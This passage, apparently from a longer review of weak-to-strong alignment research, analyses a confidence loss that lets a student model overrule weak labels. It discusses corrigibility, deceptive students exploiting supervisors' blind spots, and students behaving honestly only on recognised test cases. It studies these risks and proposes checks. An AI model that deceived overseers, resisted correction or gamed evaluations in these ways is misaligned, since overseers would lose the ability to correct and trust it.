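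Milli and colleagues call this gain the autonomy advantage. They prove that the best possible robot, which acts on its average estimate of the weights, never does worse in expectation than an obedient one, and that it obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. As the robot learns, it comes to follow orders only when they are the best choice. Its advantage eventually becomes larger with an error-prone person, but grows more slowly because that person's orders are weaker evidence.

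These results hold only if the robot has the right model of the person. Milli and colleagues give a case with three actions whose two features are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights on these features make the middle action better than both others, so a robot that considers only these two features will never carry out an order for it. Suppose the actions are routes, and the person chose the middle one because it passes a child's school, a feature the robot's model leaves out. The robot would override this correct order every time.

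In simulations, robots that lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with superfluous features obeyed more and still gained. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience until their models are reliable. They also propose that a robot obey its first ten orders and test whether its model could have made sense of each one. A robot that estimates its feature weights by maximum likelihood from a single order should nearly always agree with that order. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and it should continue to obey.

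The confidence loss favors the weak labels during the warm-up, but α rises on schedule whether or not the student has learned the task from them. A developer who knows how accurate the supervisor is can roughly check this. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the student disagrees with it on 45. At most 30 of those disagreements can correct an error, so the student must be wrong on at least 15 questions and may not have learned the intended task.

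The loss also includes no estimate of how overseers make mistakes. The robot is closer in that respect to the Bayesian method that AI agents found in Wen and colleagues' experiments, which estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of question. The robot is also assumed to share the person's goals, but whether a future AI model would do so is in dispute.

### How much evidence a label provides

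In the post *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), Abram Demski also treats weak labels as imperfect evidence, but argues that today's methods for learning from them will break down. He compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences cannot learn the typos, and so learns roughly what the corrected book would have taught. But a strong enough student could learn to predict the typos too. Human pupils often work out which answer the teacher expects, and Demski notes that this does not always take a large gap in ability.

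He also doubts that the method can go far beyond human performance. If weak labels work by pointing the student to something it saw in pretraining, the best behaviour in that data roughly limits how well the student can perform. Anything better would have to come from how the network generalizes, which need not resemble human judgement.

Demski's remedy is to treat the weak labels as virtual evidence, which multiplies the odds of a claim by some factor. This is softer than ordinary Bayesian updating, which treats an observation as certain. For example, doubling odds of 2 to 1 gives 4 to 1, which raises the probability from 67% to 80%. He adds that the total influence of the weak labels should be limited, because otherwise the soft updates only delay imitation.

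Demski gives no formula and describes the formal details as rushed, so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose a student starts with odds of 20 to 1 that it should do the task rather than imitate the supervisor, and each label doubles the odds in favour of imitation. After five labels the odds favour imitation, and after ten they have shifted towards it about a thousandfold. If each label's factor is instead the square root of the one before, starting from 2, the product of the factors never exceeds 4, and the odds still favour the task by at least 5 to 1 however many labels the student sees.

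The confidence loss reduces the weight of each weak label but does not limit the labels' total influence. Demski does not claim that limiting it would solve the rest of the problem, and he expects a limit to offer no more hope of superhuman performance than existing methods do. He also asks whether weak-to-strong training is alignment research at all, since getting good answers from bad labels is useful for any task. He answers that it matters most where accurate feedback is unavailable, and that human values are clearly such a case.

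### Mistakes, values and deception

One argument against training a model to overrule its overseers' labels is that a hardened prediction doesn't record why the model disagrees. Suppose an overseer gives a reply a 0.2 probability of being acceptable and the student gives it 0.8. The overseer may have missed a fact that makes the reply acceptable. The student may have learned, from text written by other people, a standard the overseer doesn't share. Or the student may have a goal of its own that such replies serve. At α = 0.75 the training target is 0.8 in all three cases, so training leaves the student's prediction unchanged.

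The correct answer to a factual question does not depend on what the overseer thinks, but on a question of preference, the overseer's label may be the best available statement of the right answer, or may even settle it. If a user prefers short replies, a student that confidently favours a long one is not correcting an error. On this view, it would be good if a very capable model copied people's preferences exactly as they expressed them. OpenAI's setup does not distinguish a supervisor that has the right values but misunderstands the question from one that has different values.

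A related objection is that developers would not collect labels on matters where people can only guess. They could instead train the model to follow instructions on tasks that people can check, then ask it to do a good job and harm nobody. This may well be a better starting point than poor labels, but it also relies on the model to generalize from tasks that people understand to tasks they do not, as the vault's reporter has to.

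Overruling labels is most dangerous when the labels are meant to correct the model. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, is about AI systems that cooperate when their developers try to shut them down or change them. A system pursuing a goal has a reason to resist changes to that goal, because the changed system would pursue something else. New labels are one of developers' main tools for changing a model. Suppose a model has learned a harmful preference and its developers label examples to train it out. In the single-example calculation with α above one half, even a completely certain label cannot overturn an answer the model already favours, so the harmful answers would be as hard to correct as the good ones.

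The best reply is that the overseers, not the student, choose the loss, set α and decide whether to use the result. Nothing in the loss rewards the student for resisting retraining, and the overseers can always finetune a fresh copy without the auxiliary term. A developer training a model to drop a harmful preference would presumably set α to zero. The student's departures from its labels then come from one training method, and people keep the authority to correct it.

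This reply holds as long as the overseers can recognize a bad result. But they would use the loss mainly for tasks where they cannot judge the answers well, so they need some other reason to trust the loss.

### What OpenAI's plan assumes

Burns and colleagues hoped that weak-to-strong methods would help align the first model able to do alignment research by itself, which would then help align more capable models. They listed assumptions behind this plan and wrote that these were not necessarily valid. The right-hand column below, which is not from their paper, lists what could happen to the confidence loss if each assumption failed.

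| Assumption | If it fails |
|---|---|
| Pretrained models are highly capable but have no long-term goals, so they are not deceptive | The loss strengthens answers that the student gives for strategic reasons |
| The wanted concept, such as honesty, is natural to the model | The student's own answers follow a different concept, and the loss strengthens that one |
| The learned concept withstands optimization, or needs to withstand only a little | A second model trained against the student finds bad behaviour that it approves |
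| Moderately superhuman models are enough, perhaps within a factor of 10,000 in effective compute | The student may predict its overseers too well to depart from their answers |
| Progress is gradual enough to use slightly superhuman models first | Developers have no time to test the method before they depend on it |
| Aligning a research model does not require settling hard questions about human values | Some disagreements turn on those questions, and the loss settles them in the student's favour |

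The first assumption applies only to base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act. A developer who applied the loss to a model after long reinforcement learning on real tasks would need a separate argument that the model has no goals of its own. The second assumption can fail without any deception, as may have happened on the ChatGPT preference data.

### Experiments on deception

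Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, looked for students that behave well on questions their supervisor understands and badly on the rest. They trained students of up to 6.7 billion parameters on a smaller model's labels to choose the more harmless of two chatbot replies. They added a conflicting goal in two versions of the experiment. In one, an extra loss term rewarded the student for leaning toward the harmful reply. In the other, the student also trained on 4,000 comparisons that favoured the more helpful reply.

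Their deception score is computed on the questions that a student answered correctly without the conflict but wrongly with it. It is the share of these on which the strong model, when trained on correct labels, gives the right answer a probability of at least 75% and the weak model gives it less than 75%. The scores were all around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2. They rose as the gap between the models widened. The pattern persisted when students were trained only on which reply the supervisor preferred, without probabilities, and when they were trained only on labels that were both confident and correct. Training through a model of intermediate size only partly reduced the scores.

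Yang and colleagues speak of deception, but the score measures where the errors fall and not why. A calculation that is not in their paper shows how the first kind of conflict could produce the pattern without any strategy. Let p be the student's probability for the harmless reply and w the supervisor's. The extra term is 0.5 times the cross-entropy to a definite "harmful", and it applies only while p is below one half. The gradient there is

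(p − w) + 0.5p = 1.5p − w

so p settles at w/1.5, which is below one half whenever w is below 0.75. A student that starts out leaning toward the harmful reply therefore stays there if the supervisor's confidence in the harmless one is under 75%, which is also the cutoff the researchers use for what a supervisor does not know. Test questions and shared parameters complicate this, but the match suggests that much of the effect could be mechanical.

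That extra term resembles the confidence loss but is one-sided, training the student toward its own hardened prediction only if that prediction is harmful. The experiment thus shows how such a term can preserve wrong answers where the supervisor is unsure. It does not test the confidence loss itself, which also reinforces harmless answers.

The helpfulness experiments have no such term and need another explanation. The supervisor's labels may be less consistent on questions it does not understand, which would make it easier for a competing goal to override them there. Yang and colleagues found that the score grew faster than the share of questions that only the strong model knew, and concluded that stronger models are more prone to deceive. This finding is suggestive, but deliberate deception would require the students to represent what their supervisors knew, and the finding does not show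 that they did.

*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that needs no ceiling model. This measure, "blind-spot deception", is the share of the strong model's errors in which it gives the right answer a probability below 25% while the weak model gives it between 25% and 75%. Across four training methods and two datasets, the share ranged from 0.2% to 45.7%. Its rank correlation with the variance of the strong model's confidence was 0.93, or 0.89 without the most extreme setting. Osooli and colleagues call the finding exploratory because it rests on eight settings, all with Llama models.

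Part of that correlation follows from the definition, since a model whose confidence stays near one half can never be confidently wrong. A student that met the confidence loss's targets at α = 0.75 would be confident in all its errors, so any error on a question where the supervisor was unsure would count as blind-spot deception, whatever the cause. These errors would be a practical problem even if the student had no intent to deceive, because overseers are least able to catch mistakes on such questions and the student's confidence would give them no warning.

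Real deception would do more damage to methods that let the student decide which labels it needs. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists this as a limitation, since its estimate of what the student knows might not be reliable for future models. Uzunoğlu and colleagues judge each label from the supervisor's internal activations, so a deceptive student can't influence which labels remain. Human overseers, however, would have no activations to read.

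### Checking the student against better answers

Because its results varied so much between datasets and model sizes, EleutherAI concluded that even if a model generalizes in the desired way, someone has to verify this against answers more reliable than ordinary human supervision provides. Machine-learning researchers normally keep a validation set, a group of examples with correct labels, for this purpose.

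Developers can test whether the student is more accurate than its supervisor with a fairly small set of trusted answers, because they need answers only for a random sample of the questions on which the two disagree. The student is more accurate only if it is right in more than half of those disagreements. If it is right in 60% of them, a sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about ten points, barely enough to distinguish 60% from 50%. A sample of 400 halves the margin.

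Choosing the questions is harder, because the check is informative only on questions that ordinary overseers get wrong and whose answers the developers know some other way. If people supply the trusted answers from the same evidence as before, the human simulator passes as easily as the direct translator. In the vault example, the developers could stage thefts with tampered cameras. In other fields, they might wait for an outcome, run the code, or pay experts to study a few cases at length. Even then, a student that recognized the staged cases could answer them honestly and behave differently elsewhere.

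Before training on examples where the student disagrees with the label, developers could also ask the overseers to review them and decide whether to change the label. If the student disagreed with a fifth of 10,000 labels, the overseers would have 2,000 to review, which is a lot of work but much less than labelling everything twice. This works only if the overseers can recognize their errors once someone points them out. On questions they still can't judge, developers would have to choose between the label and the student's answer.

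### Which disputes experiments could settle

Researchers could test fairly easily whether the confidence loss makes a model more inclined to argue or disobey. They could finetune two copies of an assistant on the same flawed labels, one with the auxiliary term and one without, and count how often each points out a mistaken instruction and how often each ignores a valid one. If the copy trained with the term pointed out more mistaken instructions but did not ignore more valid ones, that would be some evidence in the loss's favour.

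Researchers could also test whether capable models copy human errors more readily than today's student models copy a small model's errors. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade children supervise the strongest current models, which have read a great deal of human writing but know far more than the children. If the confidence loss still helped in that setup, the human simulator would be less of a worry. It is harder to test whether pretrained models are free of deceptive goals, because a capable deceiver would try to pass the test.

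Researchers could partly distinguish mistakes from differences in values by showing overseers the facts behind the student's answer and seeing whether they change the label. If they do, the original label was probably a mistake by their own standards, unless the model was merely persuasive. If they understand the facts and keep the label, the disagreement is about values, and no accuracy measurement can show that the student should prevail. For such questions, the advice of Milli and colleagues to err toward obedience implies a low or zero α.
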